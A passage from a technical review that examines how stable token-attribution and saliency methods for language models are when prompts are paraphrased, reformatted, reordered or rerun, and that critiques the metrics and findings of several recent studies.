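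Such a score can completely miss the effect of a paraphrase. Suppose two positive reviews have two tokens each, and both have the attributions (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1. If paraphrasing changes both to (0, 1), the similarity is still 1, although each explanation has reversed. Conversely, two reviews with the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0 even if paraphrasing changes neither explanation. Sakib and colleagues also note that noise in SHAP affects the score.

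*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests rewording on a decoder, but for generated answers rather than labels. It introduces an attribution method that uses second derivatives and compares this method with existing ones on Phi-3 medium by switching sentences between active and passive voice. A separate test adds random noise to the embeddings and averages the standard deviation of each token's score. The new method had the most stable scores in both tests, though noise in the embeddings is a much smaller change than a paraphrase.

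## Changing the prompt of a generative model

A prompt for a generative model may contain an instruction, some worked examples, retrieved passages, earlier turns of a conversation and a question. A user can reword, repeat or reorder any of these. Many systems also choose each token of the answer at random from the likely ones. Before comparing attributions, one therefore has to know whether the answer stays the same when the prompt changes and when the same prompt is run again.

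### How often the answer survives

Small changes in a prompt's layout can greatly change a language model's answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) collects earlier measurements. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues compared prompt formats that differed only in details such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points. Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which scored only 9% with the worst one. Its accuracy varied slightly more between prompts than the 7-billion-parameter version's did. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may not show such extremes.

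Sadrieh's own experiments used four more recent models from two families. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. On average, 54% of the variability per example came from the interaction between template and example, meaning that a template that helps with one question can hurt with another. This share was above 70% on two of the language-understanding datasets, ANLI and WiC.

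Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a change of template preserves the output. Two templates that each give 80% accuracy could both be right on as many as 80% of the questions or as few as 60%. Researchers studying attributions therefore have to check each answer separately and discard the questions whose answer changed. The remaining questions are a biased sample, because they are probably the ones the model answers with the most confidence. Attributions may be less stable for questions that are harder for the model.

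One could also train the model to depend less on phrasing. Sadrieh's two methods for this resolve conflicts between the training gradients of different phrasings, and they nearly halved the variance per example in fully fine-tuned models. Nobody seems to have tested whether such training also makes attributions more stable. It might not, because the BERT model that Sinha and colleagues attacked had been adversarially trained to keep its labels, and its explanations were still unstable.

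For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings produced derivatives with opposite signs. These derivatives are with respect to the model's weights, not its token embeddings, so they are not saliency scores. If every sign were random, such conflicts would still occur for 50% of the parameters with two phrasings and 88% with four.

### Separating wording from chance

If a model samples its answers, a different answer after a rewording may have nothing to do with the rewording. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, separate the two by asking for many answers to each prompt. Let $v$ be a numerical answer, $I$ what the user wants to know, and $p$ the prompt that expresses it. The variance of the answers then splits into three parts:

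$$\operatorname{Var}(v)=\operatorname{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v\mid I]\big)+\mathbb{E}_I\big[\operatorname{Var}_{p\mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v\mid p])\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(v\mid p)\big]$$

The first part of the variance comes from asking for different things, the second comes from wording the same request differently, and the third remains when the prompt is the same. Dividing each part by the total variance gives shares that add up to one.

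The prompts were estimation questions on topics such as transport and personal finance. Each question had 12 versions with different figures, and each version had about 10 paraphrases, made by translating the text through a chain of languages and back into English. Five Llama and Gemma models answered every prompt 25 times. For the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, only about 20% of the variance in the answers came from differences in what the user wanted, and most came from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the three larger models, what the user wanted accounted for around 50% of the variance.

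Wording also accounted for a larger share of the variation in the larger models' answers. Kunievsky and Evans interpret this as greater sensitivity to surface form, which could well be right. But the shares must add up to one, so a model with less random variation would have a larger wording share even if paraphrases changed its answers no more than they changed another model's.

With one answer per prompt, it would be impossible to distinguish the effect of wording from chance. The average of 25 answers still varies randomly, with 1/25 of the variance of a single answer. Kunievsky and Evans correct for this remaining variation using analysis of variance.

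The decoding method matters in the same way. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) edited part of an input in several ways and measured the share of predictions that differed from the most common one. This share was higher when the model sampled from the most likely tokens than when it used greedy decoding. Some of that increase would occur even if the edits had no effect. If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.7 and "no" with a probability of 0.3 regardless of the edit, sampling 11 answers gives an average share of 0.29, while greedy decoding gives zero.

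The same split would work for attributions, with $v$ as the score of one token. The third part would then contain noise from the attribution method, such as LIME's random masking, and any noise from explaining a newly sampled answer each time. Scoring one fixed answer string under every prompt removes the noise from sampling answers. The two studies that measured both rewordings and reruns used separate experiments for each, so their results do not provide the full split.

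### Chain-of-thought prompts

In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested whether saliency is more stable when the model writes out its reasoning. Their prompts began with eight examples. The standard prompts gave only the answer to each example, while the chain-of-thought prompts gave a short explanation first, which leads the model to explain its own answer too.

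The main model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), answered 50 questions from each of four datasets: film-review sentences from SST-2, school mathematics from GSM8K, common-sense questions from CSQA, and CoinFlip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after two people have or haven't flipped it. For GSM8K and CoinFlip, Wu and colleagues also wrote a second version of every question, with the same vocabulary and meaning but a different sentence structure. They marked in advance the tokens a person would need to find the answer, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem.

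They used four gradient scores. Two were gradient times input and the $L_1$ norm of the gradient, which adds up the absolute values of its components. The other two were contrastive versions, which explain why the model chose the answer token $y^*$ over a rival $y'$. For the norm, this gives

$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial}{\partial e_i}\big[f(y^*)-f(y')\big]\right\rVert_1$$

The average score of the relevant GSM8K tokens differed greatly between the original and reworded questions with standard prompts, but was nearly constant with chain-of-thought prompts. Results on CoinFlip were similar for GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL, but not for GPT-Neo. Wu and colleagues conclude that chain of thought makes saliency more robust to rewording.

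However, chain of thought also shrank the scores of the relevant tokens, on all four datasets and with all four methods. Multiplying every score by 0.1 divides the variance by 100 but leaves the explanation just as unstable. Suppose a rewording halves a token's score, from 0.40 to 0.20 with a standard prompt and from 0.04 to 0.02 with a chain-of-thought prompt. The raw change is ten times smaller with chain of thought, but the proportional change is the same. The plots compare raw scores on axes with very different ranges. A rank correlation, or the spread divided by the average, would have been a fairer test.

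Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores shrink because the gradient is spread over more tokens. Another explanation is that the model now takes the information from its written reasoning instead of from the question. Suppose the question is how many apples Ann has if she starts with 5 and buys 3, and the model writes "5 + 3 = 8, so the answer is". To produce the final token, it may only need to copy the 8. The gradient is computed with the written reasoning held fixed, so the "5" in the question can have a score close to zero, even though changing it to 6 would change the reasoning and then the answer. A low and steady score for the question would then be correct for the last step but misleading about the whole process. The problem is presumably larger in recent reasoning models, which write much longer chains, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable test of paraphrases on such models.

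The experiment also doesn't keep the answer fixed. GPT-J solved between one and three of the 50 GSM8K questions, depending on the prompt and the version. Nearly all the scores are therefore for wrong answers, which may differ between the original question and its rewording. In addition, the experiment compares averages over all questions. If rewording raises the scores for 25 questions and lowers them equally for the other 25, the average doesn't change.

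In another experiment, the models answered five questions from each dataset 20 times, drawing each token from the ten most likely. The scores again clustered more tightly with chain of thought. With standard prompts, however, the spread comes mostly from changes in the answer being explained. The input is the same every time, and the model usually writes only a few words, such as "The answer is", before the answer. Two runs that produce the same words and the same answer have identical gradients, so the scores can differ only if the model gives a different answer or introduces it differently. The test therefore shows that explanations of different answers differ, but it provides little evidence about how stable explanations are for a single answer.

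### The instruction around the input

Lu and colleagues examined the part of the prompt that surrounds the input. They gave GPT-JT, another model with 6 billion parameters, the same sentences in several templates and scored each token by the $L_1$ norm of the gradient of the answer's logit. One template added a plain instruction, such as a question asking whether the sentence is acceptable English. Another attributed the sentence to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". A third stated the correct answer. They averaged the scores separately for the input tokens and the surrounding prompt tokens.

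The table gives the average score of the input tokens, in thousandths. The last three columns show this score divided by the average score of the surrounding tokens.

| Dataset | Plain | Bob | Answer stated | Ratio, plain | Ratio, Bob | Ratio, answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 4.17 | 3.75 | 7.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| CSQA | 2.68 | 2.37 | 2.25 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| MNLI | 3.10 | 1.68 | 3.61 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
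| RTE | 1.95 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| SST-2 | 3.09 | 2.77 | 4.99 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Adding Bob lowered the raw scores of the input on every dataset, by as much as 46% on MNLI. But the scores of the surrounding tokens fell by about the same proportion, so the ratio between the two hardly changed. A stability test would therefore show a large change here if it used raw scores, but almost none if it used relative scores.

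The results are more troubling when the prompt states the answer. Editing the sentence then changed GPT-JT's answer in at most about 3% of cases, compared with 28% to 49% under the plain instruction. Yet the sentence's raw saliency rose on four of the five datasets and almost doubled on CoLA. The ratio fell on every dataset, but only slightly. These results don't contradict each other, because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, while Lu and colleagues replaced whole words. But they show that comparing raw saliency between two prompts can misidentify which prompt makes the model rely more on the input.

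Lu and colleagues propose that a prompt makes the output less sensitive to edits of the input when the surrounding tokens score much higher than the input. Across 15 combinations of dataset and template, the difference between the two scores correlated with sensitivity at −0.76. They report a correlation of −0.57 ($p = 0.08$) without the templates that state the answer. The Bob template doesn't fit the idea well either. It reduced the difference on all five datasets, which should have raised sensitivity, but sensitivity fell on three of them.

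Position may explain part of these scores. For CSQA, one template put background knowledge first, followed by the question, the answer options and finally the label "OUTPUT:". The average scores rose towards the point where the model answers, from 2.56 for the knowledge to 4.33 for the question and 6.37 for the options. The template's own labels, including the final one, averaged 12.86. Wu and colleagues also observed that, with standard prompts, the tokens just before the answer had the highest saliency. If being close to the answer raises a score regardless of content, moving a passage within the prompt will change its score even when the model uses it in the same way.

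These are averages over whole segments of the prompt, so they don't show whether the words inside the sentence kept their order of importance, which is what a person reading the explanation usually looks at. Liu and Chu found that the template explains more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question does, but that result is about outputs, so it doesn't show this either.

### Repeated and reordered context

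Retrieval systems often put several overlapping passages into one prompt, and conversation histories contain repetition. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of a prompt and compared the attributions only when the model's answer stayed the same. They scored whole context units, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage, instead of tokens.

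They also propose a new score called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), which measures how much a unit contributes that the rest of the prompt does not. With $C$ for the whole prompt, $C_{-i}$ for the prompt without unit $i$ and $Y$ for the model's output, it starts from the conditional mutual information of the unit and the output,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C_{-i})\big]$$

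This value is how much knowing the unit raises the log probability of the output, on average, when the rest is already known. A unit's RISE score is its value divided by the sum over all units.

For one prompt and one answer, the expression inside the brackets is the log probability with the unit minus the log probability without it. Computing the second term by deleting the unit gives the leave-one-out score. But mutual information is defined over a population of prompts, so an instruction with identical wording in every prompt has zero mutual information with any output, however much the model depends on it.

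If a prompt contains two exact copies of a passage, both receive a score of zero, because each can be recovered from the other. Rescaling then raises the scores of the other parts of the prompt. For example, if a passage has a value of 0.6 and an instruction has 0.2, their RISE scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Duplicating the passage lowers both copies to 0 and raises the instruction to 1, even though the answer stays the same.

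Sengupta and colleagues state this result for duplicates, but they also claim that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of all the original units unchanged. These claims contradict each other, because an exact copy is redundant and adding it lowers the original's score to zero. In their introductory example, two people give a traveller the same directions. Sengupta and colleagues recommend crediting the first person and giving the second a score near zero, but under the definition both get zero.

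Treating the two copies as a single unit avoids the problem, and Sengupta and colleagues include a version of the score for groups of units. But the user has to know which units repeat each other, as with redundant tokens.

The first set of results comes from 20 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset:

| Method | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap | Splitting between duplicates (lower is better) |
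|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The abstract claims that RISE is significantly more stable than perturbation methods, but RISE has by far the lowest rank correlation and also the lowest top-5 overlap. On the final measure it beats perturbation but not attention, although the text describes it as the best at suppressing redundancy. A table in the appendix gives RISE rank correlations of 0.74 for duplication, 0.69 for paraphrase and 0.72 for reordering, and splits of only 0.06 to 0.10. These figures don't match 0.31 and 0.50, and the paper doesn't reconcile them.

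Sengupta and colleagues defend the low correlation as intended, because RISE is supposed to move credit away from repeated content. The arithmetic above shows why it would. But they also say that if the output stays the same, any change in attribution is instability of the explanation and not a change in the model's behaviour. This contradicts their defence that rankings may change because the dependencies have changed. The claim is also too strong in general, because Ju and colleagues' two-stage model gave the same label even though its evidence changed completely.

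The high figure for perturbation also needs some caution, because part of the 0.81 may only reflect the fact that a model can't answer a question that isn't in its prompt. The paper lists scores for one prompt, which has five units, and perturbation assigns 0.92 to the question, 0.08 to one passage and nothing to the other three. If the question always ranks first and the order of the other four is random, the average rank correlation is already 0.5.

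For the same prompt, a simplified version of RISE gives the question a score of about zero. Sengupta and colleagues consider this an improvement because the simplified version gives more credit to the evidence. But a SQuAD passage usually comes with several questions, so the passage alone doesn't determine the answer. By the definition of RISE, the question should have a high score.

A second test used 30 prompts and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It measured how much more the answer's log probability falls after removing the two highest-scoring units than after removing the two lowest. The gap was 3.79 for RISE, with a spread of 5.48, and −3.15 for attention. Leave-one-unit-out had exactly the same figures as RISE, and they also matched to four decimal places on a measure of how credit splits between overlapping passages. Either RISE reduces to leave-one-unit-out in this test, as the formula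 suggests it could, or somebody copied a row by mistake. In both cases, the test doesn't show that RISE is better than leave-one-unit-out, the older method.

Reordering the examples in a prompt can also change what a model relies on. According to Sadrieh's review, one known cause of variation between example orders is recency bias, a tendency to favour the answers of the last examples in the prompt. If a model has this bias, moving an example to the end increases its real influence, so a faithful attribution should rise even if the final answer doesn't change. One could test for this by replacing the example's label in each position and comparing how far the answer's probability moves. The appendix figure of 0.72 for reordering covers only RISE, and it can't be used to tell whether attributions changed because the example's influence changed or because the method is erratic.

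### Explaining answers without access to the model

Users of a closed model may be able to see only the text of its answers. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, gSMILE, that needs only this text. It works much like LIME, but instead of a probability, the linear model predicts how far the answer to each altered copy of the prompt is from the answer to the original prompt. This is measured as the least total distance that the words of one answer must move in an embedding space to become the words of the other.

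To test stability, Dehghani and colleagues appended one token to each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. To test consistency, they ran the explanation method ten times on the unchanged prompt "What is the meaning of life?", using 64 altered copies of it each time.

| Model | Jaccard overlap after adding a token | Standard deviation over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
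| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.62 | 0.0046 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.45 | 0.0663 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.0331 |

They conclude that gSMILE gives stable attributions. However, if the sets of important tokens before and after the change are the same size, an overlap of 0.62 means that 77% of the tokens stayed, and an overlap of 0.44 means that 61% did. Attributions that lose 23% to 39% of their important tokens when a single irrelevant token is added are not very stable.

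It is also unclear how much of the loss the added token caused. A question about the meaning of life has many reasonable answers, so two answers to the same prompt can differ greatly. gSMILE measures all its distances from one reference answer, and the prompt with the added token gets a new reference answer. GPT-3.5 had the least variation between repeated runs and the highest overlap, as one would expect if sampling noise caused much of the change, but three models and one repeated prompt are too few to establish that it did.

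The repeated prompt probably also makes the method look better than it is. It has only six words, so there are 64 possible subsets, and 64 copies can cover a large part of them. A 40-word prompt has about a trillion subsets. Even on the short prompt, with 32 copies, the linear model explained only about 70% of the weighted variation in the distances. The rest comes from interactions between words, random differences between answers, or both.

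In another example, Dehghani and colleagues added "from men's perspective" or "from women's perspective" to the question, and GPT-3.5's explanation gave "women" more weight than "men". These are different questions with different answers, so the attributions should differ. The comparison is therefore not a test of stability, but it can show something about how the model treats the two words if the difference exceeds the noise between runs.

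Shapley values suffer from sampling noise too, although averaging reduces it. Suppose a prompt has $n$ context units, each subset of them gets one sampled answer, and each measurement of the target has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The weights in the Shapley formula give an error variance of

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}$$

for each unit's score. With five units, the standard deviation is $0.46\sigma$, compared with $1.41\sigma$ for leave-one-out, which depends on just two measurements. The Shapley value needs 32 answers, while leave-one-out needs six. Spending all 32 on repeated leave-one-out runs would lower its standard deviation to about $0.61\sigma$.

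If $\sigma$ is 0.2, each Shapley score has an error of about 0.09, so two units whose true values differ by 0.10 could easily swap ranks on a rerun of the same prompt. Computing the Shapley values over every subset does not remove this error, because the answers are sampled.

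## Tests in which the important tokens are known

If we knew which tokens a model relies on, we could easily tell a change in the model from an error in the attribution method. If a model uses only the word "refund" under both wordings and the top score moves to "broken", the method is wrong about at least one of them. Nobody knows which tokens a model relies on in an ordinary customer message, so researchers build artificial tasks in which the important tokens are known.

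### A password in irrelevant text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang group that tested random edits) hid one fact, that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin", in a long irrelevant text. The prompt begins with general instructions and ends with a question about the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they attributed the answer to the prompt's tokens and computed the hit ratio, the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the fact and the question. A perfect method would have a hit ratio of 100%.

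The table gives hit ratios in percent for Mistral 7B. TDD tracks how the model's token predictions change along the prompt, AtMan perturbs the attention to each token, and AT2 uses ablations to learn how much weight to give each part of the attention mechanism.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
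| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 13.3 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The last row is the paper's own method. A seventh existing method, attention rollout, appears only in a test on Llama 2 7B. On that model, gradient times input scored 1.68% at 4,000 tokens, worse than the 1.88% from giving every token the same score.

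Much of the fall with length is dilution by the added irrelevant tokens, though Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe it as a collapse in accuracy. AT2 gave the average relevant token 3.3 times the score of the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times at 10,000. It therefore separated the two better at the greater length, but the rest of the score was spread over more than ten times as many irrelevant tokens. For gradient saliency, the ratio was about 1.5 at both lengths.

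A method can have a very low hit ratio and still rank tokens usefully. In another test, Qwen3-14B answered questions about long texts after some of the tokens were deleted. Deleting the half that gradient saliency ranked lowest left the model with an accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 45.5% when tokens were deleted without informative scores. With 95% of the tokens deleted, accuracy fell to 10.1% using gradient saliency, 36.2% using AT2 and 51.2% using attention bias optimisation.

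A method that put its whole score on the final question would get a hit ratio of 100% without finding the password. The researchers placed the fact at depths from 10% to 90% of the text but published only the averages, so the error at each position is unknown. In an example for AT2, the misplaced scores are concentrated on punctuation and on common words such as "the" and "of".

Position does affect the model itself. When the text contained three contradictory passwords, the models consistently favoured the first one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then added a number to the attention logits of the second message, which are the values that a softmax turns into attention weights. As the number grew, the probability of the second password rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook that of the first.

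Attention bias optimisation turns this into an attribution method. It gives each input token $i$ one number $\alpha_i$, adds it to that token's attention logits in every layer, and searches for the values that minimise

$$-\log P_\alpha(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $P_\alpha$ is the model's probability with the numbers in place and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards extra attention that makes the answer $y$ more likely, and the second penalises extra attention to everything else. The $\alpha_i$ are the scores. They roughly doubled or tripled the best earlier hit ratio, but at 10,000 tokens still placed about 85% of the total on irrelevant text.

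The method is a doubtful choice where stability matters. Subtracting the same amount from every $\alpha_i$ lowers the penalty but leaves all attention weights unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between the values. The formula as published therefore has no minimum, and the scores depend partly on their random starting values and on when the search stops. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs. The method also measures which tokens would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, rather than which tokens the model relied on.

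### One example that settles the rule

Finding a password only requires copying, whereas the puzzles in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) require a model to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. In one puzzle, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. One more example, where "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to apply the rule to "i".

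The tests were five such puzzles and a simple lookup task, with 360 prompts each. The six models came from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families and had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned them on each task and discarded wrong answers. They added up the token scores within each example and counted how often the deciding example ranked first or second, since a model needs it and at least one other example to identify the rule.

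Leave-one-out applied to whole examples generally did best, usually followed by gradient saliency. Integrated gradients came last among the gradient methods on all six tasks, possibly because the path from the baseline to the prompt passes through blended embeddings that no longer represent the same puzzle. No method was reliable on the three puzzles that used English sentences.

Gradient methods tended to do worse in larger models. Asking the model which example was most informative worked better in larger models. It worked worse as the number of examples grew from 10 to 100, whereas the gradient methods mostly did not. In Zhang and colleagues' test of random edits, larger decoders had lower flip rates, but that test used leave-one-out, so its results are not evidence that gradient methods work on large models.

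The adding puzzle may make the methods look more accurate than they are. Adding two and doubling give the same result only for two letters, so the ambiguous examples all have the same length and the deciding example must have a different one. If the deciding example is longer, a sum of gradient norms over its tokens tends to be higher regardless of what the model does. Ye and colleagues also ran a version that takes the highest token score in each example, which reduces this problem.

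In theory, leave-one-out should always identify the deciding example, because the puzzle has no unique answer without it. To find out why it sometimes failed, the researchers removed that example from Gemma 2 2B's prompts and checked the model's answers. The table gives percentages. Each puzzle used its two rules equally often.

| Puzzle | Still correct, rule A | Still correct, rule B | Leave-one-out ranks the deciding example first |
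|---|---|---|---|
| Letter by place or by being different | 98.0 | 0.5 | 56.0 |
| Add or multiply | 34.5 | 65.5 | 92.2 |
| Verb or object | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Tense or article | 98.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5 | 31.5 | 51.1 |

In the verb-or-object puzzle, the model always assumes rule A unless an example rules it out. Rule A is correct in half of the prompts, and in those prompts removing the deciding example does not change the model's answer, so leave-one-out misses that example about half the time. The near-zero score is still correct, because the model would have given the same answer without the example, though Ye and colleagues treat the miss as a limitation of the method. The test counts an example as important if it is needed to solve the puzzle, but a model with a default rule may not need it.

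Default rules are probably only part of the explanation. The add-or-multiply and adjective puzzles have almost mirror-image percentages, yet leave-one-out found the deciding example in 92% of the add-or-multiply puzzles and only 51% of the adjective puzzles. The model may have low confidence in the add-or-multiply puzzles without the deciding example, so that removing it still lowers the answer's probability, but high confidence on each prompt in the adjective puzzles.

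### Preferences for places and words

In a third kind of test, no token should matter. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The models did no better than chance. For each of six attribution methods, the researchers recorded the position and identity of the highest-scoring token over 1,000 test sequences and ten training runs. An unbiased method should give its highest score to each position equally often.

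They measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If $p_i$ is the share of top tokens at place $i$, $u_i=1/20$ and $m_i$ is the average of the two, it is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i u_i\log_2\frac{u_i}{m_i}}$$

A method that chose the first place half the time, and each of the other places equally often, would score 0.45, and one that chose the first place three quarters of the time would score 0.65. The table shows preferences for places, measured on sequences of commas and full stops, and preferences for tokens, measured on sequences that contain each of 20 punctuation marks once.

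| Method | Place, BERT | Place, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

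Gradient saliency had the strongest preference for particular positions in the text in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. It was also the most stable method in Yin and colleagues' synonym tests, where every word kept its position. A preference for particular positions makes scores more stable when an edit leaves words in position and less stable when it moves them.

Suppose a text has three sentences and a method always gives the top score to whichever comes first. There are six orderings, and for any one of them, four of the other five begin with a different sentence. The top sentence would therefore change in 80% of comparisons between orderings, even if the model used the same sentence every time. A method that correctly identified the sentence the model used would give it the top score in every ordering.

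Kamp and colleagues also tested natural text, training the same encoders to detect statements of cause and effect in groups of three sentences, arranged in all six orders. Each positive text had a causal statement in every sentence, and the models were almost always right. If the top tokens come from the same sentence regardless of order, they will fall in the first, second and last positions equally often. For positive texts on ModernBERT, the distance from this even split was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for SHAP. A distance of 0.11 could mean that one position gets about 46% of the top tokens instead of 33%. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence.

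An even split doesn't prove that a method follows the model, since random scores would also produce one. An uneven split may come from the model rather than the method, because a network trained on random labels may really be most sensitive to the first token. Kamp and colleagues note that their measure combines the biases of model and method, though they expect the bias to come from the method. Methods disagree about the same trained network, but Yeh and colleagues showed that they also measure different things. Replacing each token in turn and recording how much the output changes would help to separate the two explanations.

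### Rules trained into a model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) chose the rule themselves and trained it into the model. Each of their 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B learned to answer yes or no to a description with ten fields. In one scenario, the question is whether to buy a car, and the fields include its brand, colour, condition, horsepower and price. A randomly generated decision tree using one to four of the fields determined the right answers. The training set had 100,000 descriptions written with about 1,000 sentence templates, and only copies with over 95% accuracy on new descriptions were used in the test.

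They also checked each trained model directly by giving a field 10,000 random values while holding the other fields fixed. They counted the field as relevant if the model's output changed more than 1% of the time. This is a firmer basis for deciding which tokens matter than the puzzles provide, because it covers what the model uses as well as what the task requires.

The test measures whether an attribution helps someone predict the model's answers. An agent built on GPT-5.1 received ten descriptions with the model's answers and, usually, the output of one interpretability method for them. The agent wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the remaining 90 descriptions. Gradient saliency used the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits as its target. Its scores were summed over the tokens of each field, then averaged over the ten descriptions.

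When the models had not been trained to explain themselves, agents with only the ten examples predicted 75.0% of the answers. Gradient saliency raised this to 77.9%, and relevance patching (RelP), which modifies the backward pass, raised it to 79.7%. Four other methods that inspect the model's internal state gave 73.3% to 74.9%. These gains are modest, since a program that used only the examples but assumed the rule was a decision tree reached 77.1%.

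Attributions helped agents more in finding the right fields than in finding the thresholds. On a measure that combines precision and recall for the fields they named, agents scored 61.6% with examples alone, 73.6% with gradient saliency and 78.4% with RelP.

Even with a perfect attribution method, recovering a model's rule would require pooling scores over several inputs. Suppose the rule is to buy a car only if it is used and cheap. For a new, expensive car, changing either field alone leaves the answer at no, so leave-one-out correctly gives both fields a score of zero. For a used, expensive car, only a change in price would change the answer, so the correct scores are different even though the rule is the same.

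Zhong and colleagues repeated the car scenario with different text formats. "Free" models learned from the many templates, "natural" models from one fixed sentence format, and "structured" models from lists such as "Brand: BMW". The table gives the percentage of answers predicted, again without training in explanation.

| Information beyond the ten examples | Free | Natural | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
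| None | 74.4 | 74.2 | 71.6 |
| Gradient saliency | 76.8 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| RelP | 80.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

Gradient saliency led to similar accuracy in all three formats, so conclusions pooled over ten inputs don't depend on a particular format. The gain over the examples alone was less consistent, at 2.4, 0.5 and 6.3 percentage points. These differences could be noise, because the 90% confidence interval on the "free" figure for gradient saliency is nearly four points either way.

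The experiment also doesn't vary the format for a given model. Each format had its own models with their own rules, and the "free" and "natural" models appear to have answered questions in the same format during the test. The experiment shows that the procedure works about equally well in different formats, but the scores for one car could still change completely between two descriptions of it.

Averaging over ten inputs reduces independent errors by a factor of about three, but does not reduce a constant bias towards a field. Gradient saliency gave the price an average score of 45.6 in models that ignored it, but gave the colour only 25.8 in models that used it. Prices may take more tokens, which would raise a score summed over tokens. Each field still scored higher in models that used it than in models that ignored it. With RelP, by contrast, the lowest average for a field in the rule (7.7)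 was just above the highest for a field outside it (7.3).

### Why deletion scores are no substitute

Building such tasks is laborious, and many studies instead judge an attribution by deleting the tokens it ranks highly. One version keeps each token with a probability equal to its score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. If $\Delta_s$ is how far this moves the model's output distribution, and $\Delta_0$ how far it moves when every embedding is zero, the attribution's sufficiency is

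$$\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta_s)}{\Delta_0}$$

This version of comprehensiveness keeps each token with probability $1-s_i$ and divides the resulting change in the model's output by $\Delta_0$. If a method gave every token a score of 1, the sufficiency test would delete nothing and the comprehensiveness test would delete everything, so the method would get a perfect 1 on both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in real comparisons. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, higher than gradient saliency (0.087) and integrated gradients (0.089). The random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 21 for gradient saliency and 18 for integrated gradients. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random (0.138), and it kept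 62 words.

Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

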